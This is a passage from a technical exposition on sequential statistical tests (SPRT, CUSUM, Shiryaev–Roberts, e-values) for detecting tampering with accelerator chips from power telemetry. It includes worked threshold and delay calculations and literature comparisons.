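Wald's remedy was truncation, stopping after a set number of readings even if the total has reached neither limit. The verifier might set the cap at 234 readings, twice the fixed sample size, and flag the chip if the total is then positive. Fewer than one test in a thousand would reach the cap on a chip with a shift of either zero or 0.5σ, so the cap barely changes the error rates. With a shift of 0.25σ, about one in six would. Reaching the cap therefore suggests that neither hypothesis is right, and checking the baseline may be more useful than deciding from the total. For readings that take discrete values, such as error counts, *Design and performance evaluation in Kiefer-Weiss problems* (2022) gives formulas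 that work backwards from the last permitted reading to find a truncated test's exact error rates and average length.

In the 1950s, Jack Kiefer and Lionel Weiss asked which test has the smallest average length in the worst case. Bartroff and Tartakovsky describe a nearly optimal answer by Gary Lorden, the 2-SPRT, which keeps two totals. In this example, one compares a shift of 0.25σ with no shift, and the other compares 0.25σ with 0.5σ. If the first total reaches ln(1/α), the verifier rules out "no shift" and flags the chip. If the second reaches ln(1/β), the verifier rules out 0.5σ and clears it. The residuals cancel when the totals are added, so the sum rises by exactly 0.0625 with each reading, and one total must reach its limit by reading 185. The test takes longer when the shift really is zero or 0.5σ, about 50 and 75 readings instead of 37 and 54. For normally distributed readings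 and equal error rates, Lorden found the 2-SPRT more than 99% as efficient as the best possible test for a shift halfway between the hypotheses.

An operator who can falsify some of the readings could deliberately prolong an uncapped SPRT. Fauss, Poor and Zoubir (2026), in *The Nonparametric Kiefer-Weiss Problem*, look for the best test whose average length stays within a set bound whatever the readings. If the decision to stop involves no randomness, the best test uses a fixed number of readings. Allowing some random stopping reduces the errors a little. In an example with an average of 20 coin flips, the sum of the two error rates fell from about 0.13 to 0.11, but the longest of 100,000 simulated runs took 2,150 flips. A verifier who has promised an answer by a deadline should prefer a hard cap.

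### Why clean readings delay later detection

The SPRT suits a suspect chip because any alteration is already in place when the test begins, so the shift affects every reading. The verifier should start the test from zero and use only new readings. The readings that first drew attention to the chip are likely to be unusually high even if nobody has tampered with it, so counting them again would bias the test towards flagging it.

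To watch a chip indefinitely, the verifier could drop the lower limit and let the sum run until it reaches the upper one. Fischer and Ramdas discuss this one-sided test, which never clears a chip. With an upper limit of ln(1/α), the chance of ever flagging an untouched chip is at most α, however long the test runs. If the expected shift was there from the first reading, the test is certain to flag the chip eventually.

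The test responds slowly if somebody alters the chip later. On an untouched chip the total falls by 0.125 per reading on average, so after 1,000 clean readings it is near −125. If an alteration then shifts the readings by 0.5σ, the total rises by an average of 0.125 per reading. It takes about 1,000 readings to return to zero and another 55 to reach the limit. Fauss and colleagues use the same calculation, dividing the log-likelihood ratio by the average score, to approximate how long an SPRT takes to stop favoring the wrong hypothesis.

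Clean readings lower the test's running score, with no limit on how far it can fall, and evidence of later tampering must first offset that drop before the test can raise an alarm. A clean month therefore allows roughly another month of undetected tampering. An operator who understood the test could leave the chip alone until the score was low enough to hide the tampering they planned.

This happens because the likelihood ratio compares only two possibilities, that someone altered the chip before the first reading or that no one altered it at all. A chip altered after 1,000 readings fits neither, and until about reading 2,000, no tampering fits the data better.

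Keeping the lower limit stops an untouched chip from building up a large negative total, because the verifier clears the chip when the total reaches −4.6 and can start a new test from zero. *An overview of risk‐adjusted charts* (Grigg and Farewell, 2004) includes a resetting SPRT of this kind among methods for monitoring outcomes such as heart surgery results. But every new test brings another chance of a false alarm. If tests average 37 readings and have a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand, an untouched chip would set off an alarm about every 37,000 readings, or roughly every ten hours at one reading a second. Across 10,000 chips that would be around 20,000 false alarms a day, so continuous monitoring needs a much higher upper limit. Page's CUSUM test prevents even a small negative total from building up by restarting the sum from zero as soon as it turns negative.

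## CUSUM: watching continuously for a change

The statistician E. S. Page published the cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, in *Continuous Inspection Schemes* (1954) to help factories notice when a process had gone out of adjustment. Walter Shewhart's control charts, already in use, compared each measurement with fixed limits. Bourazas explains in *SPC slides 7* that this works well for large, abrupt changes but ignores the recent history in which evidence of a small, lasting change builds up.

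The CUSUM is a series of SPRTs run one after another. Each test starts at zero and has its lower limit at zero, so the verifier stops it as soon as the accumulated evidence favors no tampering, then starts a new test with the next reading. The series ends in an alarm when a test reaches the upper limit. On an untouched chip, most tests are very short, averaging about three readings when the verifier is testing for the 5-watt alteration, and almost none raises an alarm.

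The score for each reading was δx − δ²/2, which equals δ(x − δ/2). Dividing by δ changes only the scale and leaves x − k, where the reference value k is half the shift to be detected. After each reading, the verifier updates a single number:

S = max(0, S + x − k)

and raises an alarm when S reaches the threshold h.

### Ten readings by hand

To keep the example short, we use an alteration of 10 watts (1σ), which gives k = 0.5, and a low threshold of h = 4. Somebody alters the chip just before the fifth reading.

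| Reading | Residual x | x − k | S | Plain running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| 2 | −1.1 | −1.6 | 0 | −1.7 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −1.3 |
| 4 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.2 | −1.5 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.3 | −0.4 |
| 6 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 1.0 | −0.7 |
| 7 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 0.7 |
| 8 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 4.7 | 3.0 |

The alarm comes at the tenth reading, the sixth since the alteration. No residual is above 1.9, and a single-reading limit with the same false alarm rate would be about 2.75, so none of these readings would have triggered an alarm on its own.

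The last column adds up the same numbers without restarting, as the one-sided SPRT does. This total is still below 4 at the tenth reading because the low readings at the start pulled it down. S always equals this total minus the lowest value the total has reached, counting its starting value of zero. At the tenth reading that is 3.0 − (−1.7) = 4.7.

The last zero also gives an estimate of when the change began. S was last at zero after the second reading, so the most likely start is the third reading, two readings before the true start. An inspector could use this estimate to decide which access logs or camera recordings to check first.

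The verifier also runs a second sum, max(0, S − x − k), to catch falls in power. The second sum roughly halves the average time to a false alarm unless the verifier raises both thresholds slightly.

Practitioners usually reset S to zero after an alarm. Lau and Gandy (2012), in *Optimality of Non-Restarting CUSUM charts*, point out that this made sense in industry, where an alarm led to a repair. Some practitioners restart at h/2 instead, which gives a quicker second alarm if the repair failed. Where nobody can reset the process, as with a hospital whose results have worsened, Lau and Gandy let the sum continue but cap it at an upper boundary. The alarm then stays on while the problem lasts and switches off reasonably soon afterwards. A verifier who cannot inspect a chip immediately is in a similar position.

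### What Lorden and Moustakides proved

Page designed the test to be practical and did not prove that it was the best available. A proof first required defining the delay, which depends on when the change happens and on the readings before it. Bartroff and Tartakovsky note that no rule has the shortest average delay for every possible time of change.

*Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution* (Lorden, 1971) judges a detection rule by its worst-case delay. This is the largest average delay from the change to the alarm, over every possible time of change and every possible run of readings before it. The paper compares all rules whose average time to false alarm is at least γ readings. As γ grows, the ratio of the CUSUM's worst-case delay to the smallest possible one approaches one.

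Part of the proof treats the CUSUM as a family of one-sided SPRTs, with a new test starting at every reading and an alarm as soon as any test reaches its limit. If each test has a chance of at most 1/γ of ever flagging an untouched chip, the family runs for at least γ readings on average before a false alarm. The family is also at least as fast as the test that started when the change occurred. That test must reach a log-likelihood ratio of ln γ, so its delay is roughly ln γ divided by the average score per reading after the change. For a shift of δ, that average is δ²/2. The harder part of the proof was showing that no other rule can do much better.

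Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, showed that CUSUM is optimal for any γ, not just large values. If CUSUM's threshold gives an average time to false alarm of exactly γ, no rule that meets the same false-alarm requirement has a smaller worst-case delay.

Both theorems assume that the readings are independent, that they follow one known distribution before the change and another known distribution after it, and that the change is sudden and permanent. Telemetry from a working accelerator will not meet all of these conditions. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) describes Tze Leung Lai's extension to dependent readings. The verifier scores each reading by how probable it is given the earlier ones, and the test is again close to the best possible when false alarms are rare, but the verifier must also know the form of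 the dependence.

The worst-case definition suits tampering. Veeravalli and Banerjee report a later result by Moustakides that Lorden's measure is the delay against an adversary who watches the readings and uses them to choose when the change happens. An operator who sees the telemetry could calculate S and wait until it was zero before altering the chip, which is the worst case for the CUSUM because S is never below zero.

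An operator who waits until S is zero before tampering delays detection only slightly. *Numerical Comparison of CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (Moustakides, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky, 2009) gives detection delays for a CUSUM that gives a false alarm every 10,000 readings on average. A shift of 0.5σ takes 48.6 readings to detect if it begins when S is zero, compared with 45.5 if it begins at an arbitrary time long after monitoring started. The operator could delay detection much more by choosing a smaller shift than the verifier expects, which neither theorem covers.

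### One false alarm in a hundred years

To set the threshold, the verifier needs to know how long the CUSUM runs before it raises an alarm. Statisticians call this the average run length. On an untouched chip it is the average time to false alarm, and on an altered chip it is the average detection delay. There is no simple exact formula, but David Siegmund published a good approximation in 1985:

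average run length ≈ (exp(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) / (2Δ²)

where Δ = shift − k and b = h + 1.166. Δ is the average change in the sum per reading when it is away from zero. The 1.166 corrects for overshoot. *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of the CUSUM chart* (2024) uses this approximation for its simplicity and notes that Woodall and Adams had recommended it in 1993.

Suppose the verifier takes one power reading an hour from each chip and will accept one false alarm per chip every 100 years, or 876,000 hours, on average. The alteration to be detected again adds 5 watts, or 0.5σ, so k = 0.25. On an untouched chip the shift is zero and Δ = −0.25, so the verifier has to solve

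(exp(0.5b) − 0.5b − 1) / 0.125 = 876,000

The exponential term dominates, so exp(0.5b) must be about 109,500. That gives 0.5b = 11.6 and b = 23.2, so the threshold h is about 22.

On the altered chip Δ = +0.25, the exponential almost vanishes, and the average delay is

(11.6 − 1) / 0.125 ≈ 85 hours

or about three and a half days. A rougher estimate gives nearly the same answer. S now rises by 0.25 an hour on average and has to climb to 22, which takes 88 hours. The delay has a standard deviation of about 34 hours, so most alarms would come between two and five days after the alteration.

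A limit on single readings is far slower to detect this change. To give one false alarm in 876,000 readings, the limit has to be 4.73σ. A reading from the altered chip must still land 4.23σ above the new average to cross it, which happens about once in 84,000 hours, so the verifier would wait nearly ten years on average for an alarm. The single-reading limit is faster for very large shifts. It detects a shift of 5σ within two hours on average, while this CUSUM needs about five.

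The 100 years is an average, so a false alarm can come at any time, with a chance close to 1% in each year of monitoring. Across 10,000 chips, that is about two false alarms a week, so a verifier responsible for a whole fleet would need a higher threshold.

Siegmund's formula agrees closely with numerical calculations. For a CUSUM tuned to a shift of 0.5σ, Moustakides and colleagues found a threshold that gives a false alarm every 9,999 readings on average. At that threshold, the formula gives 10,016. It gives a detection delay of 49.1 readings, and they calculated 48.6. For a shift of 0.1σ, both methods give a delay of about 605 readings. For a CUSUM tuned to a shift of 1σ with a threshold of 5, the formula gives an average of 938 readings to a false alarm, and Lau and Gandy obtained about 930 by a different numerical method. Moustakides and colleagues' tables only cover false-alarm intervals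 up to 10,000 readings. But for normally distributed noise, the interval given by the formula grows exponentially at the correct rate as the threshold rises, so its percentage error should stay small at an interval of 876,000 readings.

A verifier who wants a guarantee can use a cruder bound, which *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) derives from the chain of short tests. The average time to a false alarm is the average length of one test divided by its chance of ending in an alarm. Each test lasts at least one reading, and its chance of ending in an alarm is at most exp(−a), where a is the threshold on the log-likelihood scale, so the average time to a false alarm is at least exp(a). For 876,000 readings, a is 13.7, and dividing by δ = 0.5 gives h = 27.4. This threshold lengthens the delay from 85 hours to 106. The bound is very cautious, since by Siegmund's formula this threshold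 would give a false alarm only about every 1,400 years.

### How the delay grows

The table repeats the calculation for other shifts, with k at half the shift and the false alarm rate at one per chip per 100 years.

| Shift | k | h | Average delay, CUSUM | Average delay, single-reading limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1σ | 0.5 | 11.8 | 24 hours | 14 months |
| 0.5σ | 0.25 | 22.0 | 85 hours | 9.6 years |
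| 0.25σ | 0.125 | 39.7 | 12 days | 30 years |
| 0.1σ | 0.05 | 82.7 | 62 days | 61 years |

For the smallest of these shifts, a single-reading limit raises an alarm hardly sooner than it would raise a false one. Veeravalli and Banerjee plot a series of readings whose average rises by 0.1σ partway through, and the change is invisible to the eye. A CUSUM tuned to that shift would take two months to detect it with hourly readings, which may be acceptable if the operator intends to use the alteration for years.

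The pattern in the table follows from Siegmund's formula. With k = δ/2 and a long average time to false alarm γ, it reduces to

delay ≈ (2/δ²) × (ln(γδ²/2) − 1)

The delay therefore grows only with the logarithm of γ. For the 0.5σ shift, it is 48 hours if the verifier accepts one false alarm per chip per year, 66 hours for one in ten years, 85 hours for one in 100 years and 103 hours for one in 1,000 years. Each tenfold reduction in false alarms adds about 18 hours. If the verifier instead used a limit on single readings, going from one false alarm per chip in 100 years to one in 1,000 years would raise the delay from under ten years to 78 years.

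The size of the shift matters much more, because the delay is roughly proportional to its inverse square. Halving the shift from 0.5σ to 0.25σ multiplies the delay by about 3.5, rather than four, because δ² also appears inside the logarithm. If a CUSUM is too slow, reducing σ usually helps more than tolerating more false alarms. A better power model that cut the scatter from 10 watts to 5 would turn the 5-watt alteration into a shift of 1σ and reduce the delay from 85 hours to 24.

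More frequent readings also help if each adds new information. With one independent reading a second, 100 years contain 3.2 billion readings instead of 876,000. The threshold for the 0.5σ shift rises from 22 to 38 and the delay from 85 readings to 150, but 150 readings take two and a half minutes. However, readings a second apart are rarely independent, and the CUSUM is very sensitive to dependence between readings.

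### When successive readings resemble each other

Hourly readings can be autocorrelated too, because room temperature changes over the day and a long job may keep a chip slightly above its predicted power for many hours. Suppose each residual carries over half of the previous one, an autocorrelation of 0.5, and the verifier ignores this. The residuals still have a standard deviation of one, so a plot of their distribution would show nothing wrong.

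The damage appears in the sum. For n independent residuals the variance of the total is n. With an autocorrelation of φ, high readings tend to follow high readings, and over long stretches the variance approaches n(1 + φ)/(1 − φ). For φ = 0.5 that is 3n. Statisticians call the factor, 3 in this case, the long-run variance. Writing it as v, Siegmund's formula becomes approximately

average run length ≈ v × (exp(−2Δb/v) + 2Δb/v − 1) / (2Δ²)

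With h still at 22, the exponent on an untouched chip falls from 11.6 to 3.9. The average time to a false alarm drops from 100 years to about 1,030 hours, or six weeks. Across 10,000 chips, false alarms rise from two a week to about 1,600 a week.

Even weak autocorrelation greatly shortens the 100 years, because v divides the exponent. The same formula gives about 15 years for an autocorrelation of 0.1 and about three years for 0.2. A verifier could easily miss an autocorrelation of 0.1 in a short baseline.

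The verifier can correct for autocorrelation by raising the threshold until the modified formula again gives 100 years. For φ = 0.5, this raises h to about 62 and the delay in detecting a 0.5σ shift to 228 hours (nine and a half days), nearly three times as long as with independent readings. The delay is the same if the verifier instead subtracts the predictable part of each residual, as described earlier for readings a second apart, and then uses a retuned CUSUM.

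Both corrections need a good estimate of φ. If the verifier sets the threshold using an estimate of 0.4 when φ is really 0.5, the average time to a false alarm is about 12 years instead of 100. Correlation that fades over days or weeks is even harder to estimate, because a month-long baseline contains few independent examples of it. It is therefore safer to check the false-alarm rate directly by running the finished CUSUM on long stretches of telemetry from untampered chips.

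### Outliers and an estimated baseline

A bell curve makes extreme readings almost impossible, but telemetry contains glitches and sudden load changes. A common model for such noise is Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which produces many more outliers than a bell curve with the same standard deviation. With this noise, about one residual in 52,000 exceeds 22.3σ, enough to push S from zero past the threshold in a single step. The average time to a false alarm therefore falls from 100 years to less than six.

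The same noise increases false alarms much more for a single-reading limit. Residuals above 4.73σ now occur about once in 520 readings, so false alarms come every three weeks instead of every 100 years. The CUSUM is less affected because most outliers are too small to reach its threshold alone, and S usually falls back to zero after each one.

Capping residuals at ±3 before adding them removes most of the problem. No reading can then add more than 2.75 to the sum, so an alarm needs at least eight high readings. In this example, the cap brings the average time to a false alarm back above 100 years and lengthens the delay in detecting a 0.5σ shift by only a few percent.

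A more thorough remedy, studied in *Signed Sequential Rank CUSUMs* (2017), is to replace each residual with its sign and the rank of its size among the residuals so far. An enormous outlier then counts only as the largest residual to date. If the noise is symmetric around zero, the verifier doesn't need to know its shape, because the false-alarm rate doesn't depend on it. In simulations with small shifts, the rank CUSUM performed like an ordinary CUSUM on a shift 0.98 times as large when the noise was normal, and 1.37 times as large when it followed the t distribution. By the inverse-square rule, the rank CUSUM needs about 4% more readings than an ordinary one under normal noise, and a little over half as many under t-distributed noise.

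This analysis still assumes that the verifier knows the normal average and σ exactly. In practice, the verifier estimates both from a limited set of baseline readings. The average of n independent readings has a standard error of σ/√n, and for about one chip in six, the estimated average will be too low by at least that much. The table shows how an error of this size affects a CUSUM with k = 0.25 and h = 22.

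| Baseline readings | Time to collect them | Standard error | Average time to false alarm if the baseline is too low by one standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 days | 0.1σ | 2.7 years |
| 1,000 | 6 weeks | 0.03σ | 30 years |
| 10,000 | 14 months | 0.01σ | 68 years |

A baseline that is too high makes false alarms rarer but slows detection. If it is 0.1σ too high, a 0.5σ shift takes 132 hours to detect instead of 85. The two kinds of error don't cancel across a fleet, because the chips with low baselines produce nearly all the false alarms. If every chip's baseline were estimated from 100 readings and left uncorrected, the fleet would have nearly 60 times as many false alarms as intended. Underestimating σ by 10% also makes false alarms more frequent, reducing the 100 years to about 14.

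The delay is much less sensitive to such errors than the false-alarm rate. The usual approach is to fix the false-alarm rate and minimise the delay. For uncertain baselines, Mei (2006), in *Sequential Change-Point Detection When Unknown Parameters Are Present in the Pre-Change Distribution*, fixes the delay for a particular kind of change and looks for the rule with the fewest false alarms across the possible baselines. A verifier with a short baseline could likewise promise to detect a 0.5σ alteration within, for example, a week, but could not yet promise how often untouched chips would raise an alarm.

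## Choosing a test when the size and timing of tampering are unknown

The verifier has to choose a CUSUM's reference value before knowing how large a shift the tampering will cause, and guessing too high can delay detection by years. Suppose the true shift is 0.1σ, but the verifier tunes the hourly CUSUM to 0.5σ, with one false alarm per chip per 100 years. The sum then tends to fall, as it does on an untouched chip, so an alarm needs an unusually long run of high readings, which takes about 2.7 years on average. A CUSUM tuned to 0.1σ would take about two months. Romano, Eckley and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Online Changepoint Detection via Functional Pruning CUSUM Statistics*, warn that a CUSUM can have almost no power to detect shifts less than half the size it assumes.

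Guessing too low does less harm than guessing too high. The CUSUM tuned to 0.1σ takes 184 hours to detect a 0.5σ shift and 88 hours to detect a 1σ shift, compared with 85 and 24 hours for a CUSUM tuned to the correct size. Even 88 hours would be too slow if the operator needed only a day to steal a key. Several tests don't require choosing a single shift size, and nuclear material accountants have compared some of them on plutonium balances.

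### Testing for several sizes at once

The simplest remedy is to run several CUSUMs in parallel, for example with tunings of 1σ, 0.5σ, 0.25σ and 0.1σ, and raise an alarm when any of them crosses its threshold. Each one adds false alarms, so the verifier allows each a quarter of the total, or one per chip every 400 years. Detection delay grows only with the logarithm of the average time between false alarms, so detection takes 12–19% longer than with a single CUSUM tuned to the actual size of the shift. Shifts between the chosen sizes take a little longer still. A shift of 0.17σ, for example, takes about a month to detect instead of 24 days.

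The generalised likelihood ratio test covers every size. For each possible starting time, it asks which shift would best explain the readings since then. With normally distributed noise, the best-fitting shift is simply their average, and the log-likelihood ratio becomes

score = (sum of the last w residuals)² / 2w

The test takes the largest score over all values of w. If the last 100 residuals add up to 40, the score is 1,600/200 = 8. If the last 400 add up to 80, the score is also 8, so an average shift of 0.4σ over 100 residuals counts as much as one of 0.2σ over 400. The test also estimates when the change began and how large it is. For the ten readings worked by hand earlier, where the true shift was 1σ from the fifth reading, it estimates a shift of 1.09σ starting at the third.

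The table compares average detection delays with hourly readings and a false alarm rate of one per chip per 100 years. The last column is a rougher approximation than the others.

| True shift | CUSUM tuned to 0.5σ | CUSUM tuned to 0.1σ | Four CUSUMs | Generalised likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1σ | 30 hours | 88 hours | 27 hours | 26 hours |
| 0.5σ | 85 hours | 184 hours | 96 hours | 100 hours |
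| 0.25σ | 22 days | 17 days | 14 days | 16 days |
| 0.1σ | 2.7 years | 62 days | 73 days | 100 days |

The generalised likelihood ratio is slow to detect the smallest shift because it uses one threshold for all values of w. A year contains many more separate short stretches than long ones, so short stretches cause most of the false alarms. The threshold that limits these false alarms is higher than necessary for long stretches. Four CUSUMs, each with its own threshold, avoid this problem.

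Computing the test directly also takes more computation over time, because every new reading adds another possible starting time. At one reading a second, there would be over 31 million after a year. Romano and colleagues found that most starting times can never again give the largest score, so their algorithm, FOCuS, discards them. After a million readings, it keeps fewer than 15 on average for each direction of change. It can process a million readings in under a second on an ordinary computer, and *focus and focus-cpt* (2026) provides it as software for R and Python. In Romano and colleagues' simulations, a set of ten CUSUMs detected the shift slightly sooner than FOCuS when its true size matched one of the ten, but could take much longer when it did not. With 20 CUSUMs there was little difference.

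### Windows and weighted averages

Considering only starting times within a recent window also limits the computation. Xie, Moustakides and Xie (2022), in *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection*, note that the window must be at least as long as the detection delay. For a 0.1σ shift, that is about 2,400 hourly readings.

Xie and colleagues' own test needs a much shorter window. It estimates the shift from the last w readings, uses the estimate to score the next reading, and adds that score to an ordinary CUSUM. The estimate has a variance of 1/w, which reduces the average score after a change from δ²/2 to (δ² − 1/w)/2. For a 0.1σ shift, the window must therefore exceed 100 readings, or the sum will not rise on average. With 400 readings, the sum rises at three quarters of the ideal rate once the window contains only readings from the altered chip. Xie and colleagues also suggest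 running windows of several lengths in parallel, so the verifier doesn't have to choose one.

An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) has no sharp window. After each reading the verifier computes

new average = (1 − λ) × old average + λ × reading

and raises an alarm if the average moves too far from zero. Older readings gradually lose weight, and the average reflects roughly the last 1/λ of them. It is easy to compute and explain, but choosing λ raises the same problem as choosing k. With λ = 0.05, a lasting shift of 0.1σ moves the average by only 0.6 of its own standard deviation, which is far too little for a reliable alarm. With λ = 0.001 it moves by 4.5 standard deviations, but takes months to do so.

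### Tampering that grows, stops or comes back

For an abrupt and lasting alteration of unknown size, it is hard to do better than running a few CUSUMs in parallel, each tuned to a different size of change. If the tampering may be gradual, one of them needs to be tuned to a small change. When an operator increases an alteration by 0.1σ a month, the CUSUM tuned to 0.5σ takes about three months to raise an alarm, and the one tuned to 0.1σ takes about two.

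Temporary tampering may end before a CUSUM reaches its threshold. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (Sokolov, Spivak and Tartakovsky, 2022) argues that if an alarm is useless once the change has ended, the verifier should maximise the chance of detection within the time available rather than minimise the average delay. The paper derives a suitable test for each of three cases. If the verifier knows how long the change will last, the test is a moving sum over that many readings. If the verifier knows only an upper limit, it is a CUSUM restricted to a window of that length, and if the verifier knows nothing about the duration, it is the ordinary CUSUM. For a 1σ change that lasts 24 hours, with hourly readings and the usual average of 100 years between false alarms, a 24-hour moving sum detects the change roughly 70% of the time and a CUSUM tuned to 1σ roughly 60%. The moving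 sum loses this advantage if the operator chooses a different duration.

Intermittent tampering can escape a CUSUM because the statistic falls between episodes. Suppose an operator applies a 0.5σ alteration for one day in every four. The CUSUM tuned to 0.5σ rises by about 6 that day, short of its threshold of 22, and then returns to zero over the next three. But the average shift over the cycle is 0.125σ, and a CUSUM tuned to that would detect the pattern in about six weeks. Tuning a CUSUM to a small shift therefore helps detect repeated short tampering as well as slow tampering.

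### The Shiryaev–Roberts test

The CUSUM judges a chip by the single starting time that makes tampering look most likely. The Shiryaev–Roberts test instead adds up the evidence for all possible starting times. If L is the likelihood ratio of the latest reading, the verifier updates

R = (R + 1) × L

and raises an alarm when R crosses a threshold. The 1 represents the possibility that tampering began with this reading.

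Moustakides and colleagues compared the two tests with both set to give one false alarm per 10,000 readings. For a 0.1σ shift that begins long after monitoring starts, Shiryaev–Roberts needs 516 readings on average to detect it and the CUSUM needs 531. If the shift is present from the start, which is the worst case for both, Shiryaev–Roberts needs 684 and the CUSUM 605. At 0.5σ the tests differ by less than four readings in both cases. An operator who can see the telemetry would start tampering at the worst moment for detection, which slightly favours the CUSUM. The main attraction of Shiryaev–Roberts is that summing the evidence over possible starting times lets the designer guarantee a false-alarm rate without knowing the shape of the noise.

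### Two guarantees about false alarms

All the thresholds so far guarantee a long average time to a false alarm. With an average of 100 years, the chance of a false alarm on an untouched chip reaches about 10% within ten years, and if monitoring never stops, a false alarm is certain. A stricter guarantee limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, for example to 1%. A power-one test meets such a limit and is still certain to detect tampering eventually. The one-sided SPRT is an example, provided the shift is present from the first reading and is more than half the assumed size.

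E-values extend this idea to noise whose distribution is unknown. They are non-negative scores that average at most one when nothing is wrong. Suppose the verifier records only whether each reading is above or below the baseline, and on an untouched chip both are equally likely whatever the earlier readings were. A score of 1.2 for "above" and 0.8 for "below" then averages exactly one. If five readings are above, above, below, above and above, the running product of the scores is 1.2, 1.44, 1.15, 1.38 and 1.66.

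*Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) surveys this approach. It treats the product as the money of a gambler who starts with one unit and bets that the chip has changed. On an untouched chip the bets are fair, so no rule for when to stop can give the gambler more than one unit on average. A gambler who plans to stop at 100 units therefore reaches that amount at most 1% of the time. More generally, the chance that the product ever reaches 1/α on an untouched chip is at most α, a result known as Ville's inequality. The verifier can check the product after every reading and stop at any time without weakening this guarantee. Kimpson and colleagues' test on datacentre power uses e-values in this way.

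A 0.5σ shift present from the start puts 69% of readings above the baseline, and the product reaches 100 after about 80 readings. If the verifier does not know how large a bet to make, it can average the products from several bets, and the average is also a valid e-value. With four bets, the average reaches 100 by the time the best product reaches 400, which adds only a few dozen readings.

Ville's inequality requires each score to average at most one given everything that came before. Autocorrelation breaks this condition, and so does a wrong baseline. With an autocorrelation of 0.5, a reading above the baseline has a two-in-three chance of being followed by another one above it, so the next score averages 1.07. With e-values, the verifier does not need to know the shape of the noise, but still has to model the normal level and how readings depend on each other.

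### What the stricter guarantee costs when tampering comes late

A single product has the same weakness as the one-sided SPRT. In this example, the product is typically about a billionth after 1,000 clean readings. The verifier can avoid this by starting a new product at every reading. To limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, each product needs a starting weight, and the weights must add up to no more than one. Since monitoring may go on indefinitely, products that start late must have very small weights.

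Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, give the product that starts at reading s a weight that shrinks slightly faster than 1/s. With hourly readings, a product that starts after a year has a weight of about one in 1.5 million. If tampering begins then, the evidence must overcome this factor as well as the usual threshold. The detection delay therefore grows without limit, with the logarithm of the time of the change, as Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) point out in *E-detectors*.

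Limiting the chance that a chip ever raises a false alarm adds a moderate delay to detection. With likelihood ratios for a known shift of 0.5σ as the e-values and a 1% limit per chip, the average delay is roughly 100 hours if tampering begins after a month, 124 hours after a year and 146 hours after ten years. A Shiryaev–Roberts test that averages 100 years to a false alarm takes about 80 hours whenever tampering begins. Lowering the limit to one in a million per chip keeps the chance of any false alarm across 10,000 chips to about 1%, but raises the delay to about eight days if tampering begins after a year. These figures assume a perfect baseline, and the limit does not cover alarms from benign faults.

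Detection takes longer if the verifier does not know a chip's normal level and only looks for a change from one level to another. Saha and Ramdas show that the average delay is then infinite under the stricter guarantee. The level after tampering could be another chip's normal level, and the test must have a high chance of never raising an alarm on that chip. The test therefore has some chance, however small, of never detecting the change, so they give delays that hold with high probability instead of averages. Under the average-time guarantee, the average delay remains finite.

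### E-detectors

If every product has a starting weight of one, their sum is an e-detector, which guarantees a long average time to a false alarm. Shin and colleagues define an e-detector as a non-negative score whose average on an untouched chip, whenever the verifier stops, is at most the average number of readings taken. The Shiryaev–Roberts update produces one if an e-value replaces the likelihood ratio. For the five readings above, the total after each reading is 1.2, 2.64, 2.91, 4.69 and 6.83. On an untouched chip, it would average 5 after five readings.

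The guarantee follows from the definition. If the verifier raises an alarm when the total reaches b, the average total at the alarm is at least b, so the average number of readings is also at least b. For 100 years of hourly readings, the threshold is 876,000. Using only "above" and "below", this test takes at most about ten days on average to detect a 0.5σ shift. The CUSUM takes three and a half days, but its threshold depends on the noise following a bell curve.

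Shin and colleagues tested their method on the point differences in the Cleveland Cavaliers' basketball games, assuming only that no difference would exceed 80 points. They set the method to run for an average of at least 1,000 games before a false alarm, and it detected the team's improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned. Accelerator telemetry also has an irregular distribution, but it provides far more readings, so a verifier can often estimate the noise distribution and use a test that detects changes sooner.

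### Is the average time to a false alarm a good measure?

According to Veeravalli and Banerjee, the average time to a false alarm became the standard measure because it doesn't require a probability distribution for the time of the change. The chance of a false alarm before the change is only defined with such a distribution, which a verifier would struggle to justify for tampering.

However, a rule with a long average time to a false alarm can still raise false alarms early. *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (Ramdas, 2026) gives the example of a rule that raises an alarm at either the first or the seventh reading, with equal probability. Its average is four readings, but half of its false alarms come at the first. A more realistic rule uses a low limit for the first reading and a higher one afterwards. It averages 100 readings to a false alarm but has a 10% chance of one at the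 first reading. In return, it has a 39% chance of detecting a 1σ shift at the first reading if the shift is already there, compared with 9% for a rule that spreads its false alarms evenly. Its worst-case delay is slightly longer, at 11.5 readings instead of 10.8. A verifier might accept the early false alarms and longer delay for a newly delivered chip that someone may have altered in transit.

The main defence of the average is that for common tests, unlike these examples, it approximately determines the chance of a false alarm in any period. *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times* shows that for a class of tests including CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts, the time to a false alarm is approximately exponentially distributed when false alarms are rare. In an example from *Controlling the EWMA S² control chart false alarm behavior* (2021), an EWMA chart for variance was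 set to have a 25% chance of a false alarm within 1,000 readings. When the normal variance was known, it averaged about 3,450 readings to a false alarm, close to the 3,476 that an exponential distribution would give.

The average time to a false alarm is harder to defend as a measure when the baseline is uncertain or readings depend on each other. Suppose one sensor in a hundred is stuck and can never raise an alarm. The average across all the sensors is then infinite, even if the other 99 each raise a false alarm every week. Yajun Mei's criticism of the measure started a debate. One reply, *Discussion on "Is average run length to false alarm always an informative criterion?"* (2008), agreed with Mei and proposed limiting the probability of false detection locally instead. Chan and Lai suggested a Bayesian treatment of the uncertain baseline.

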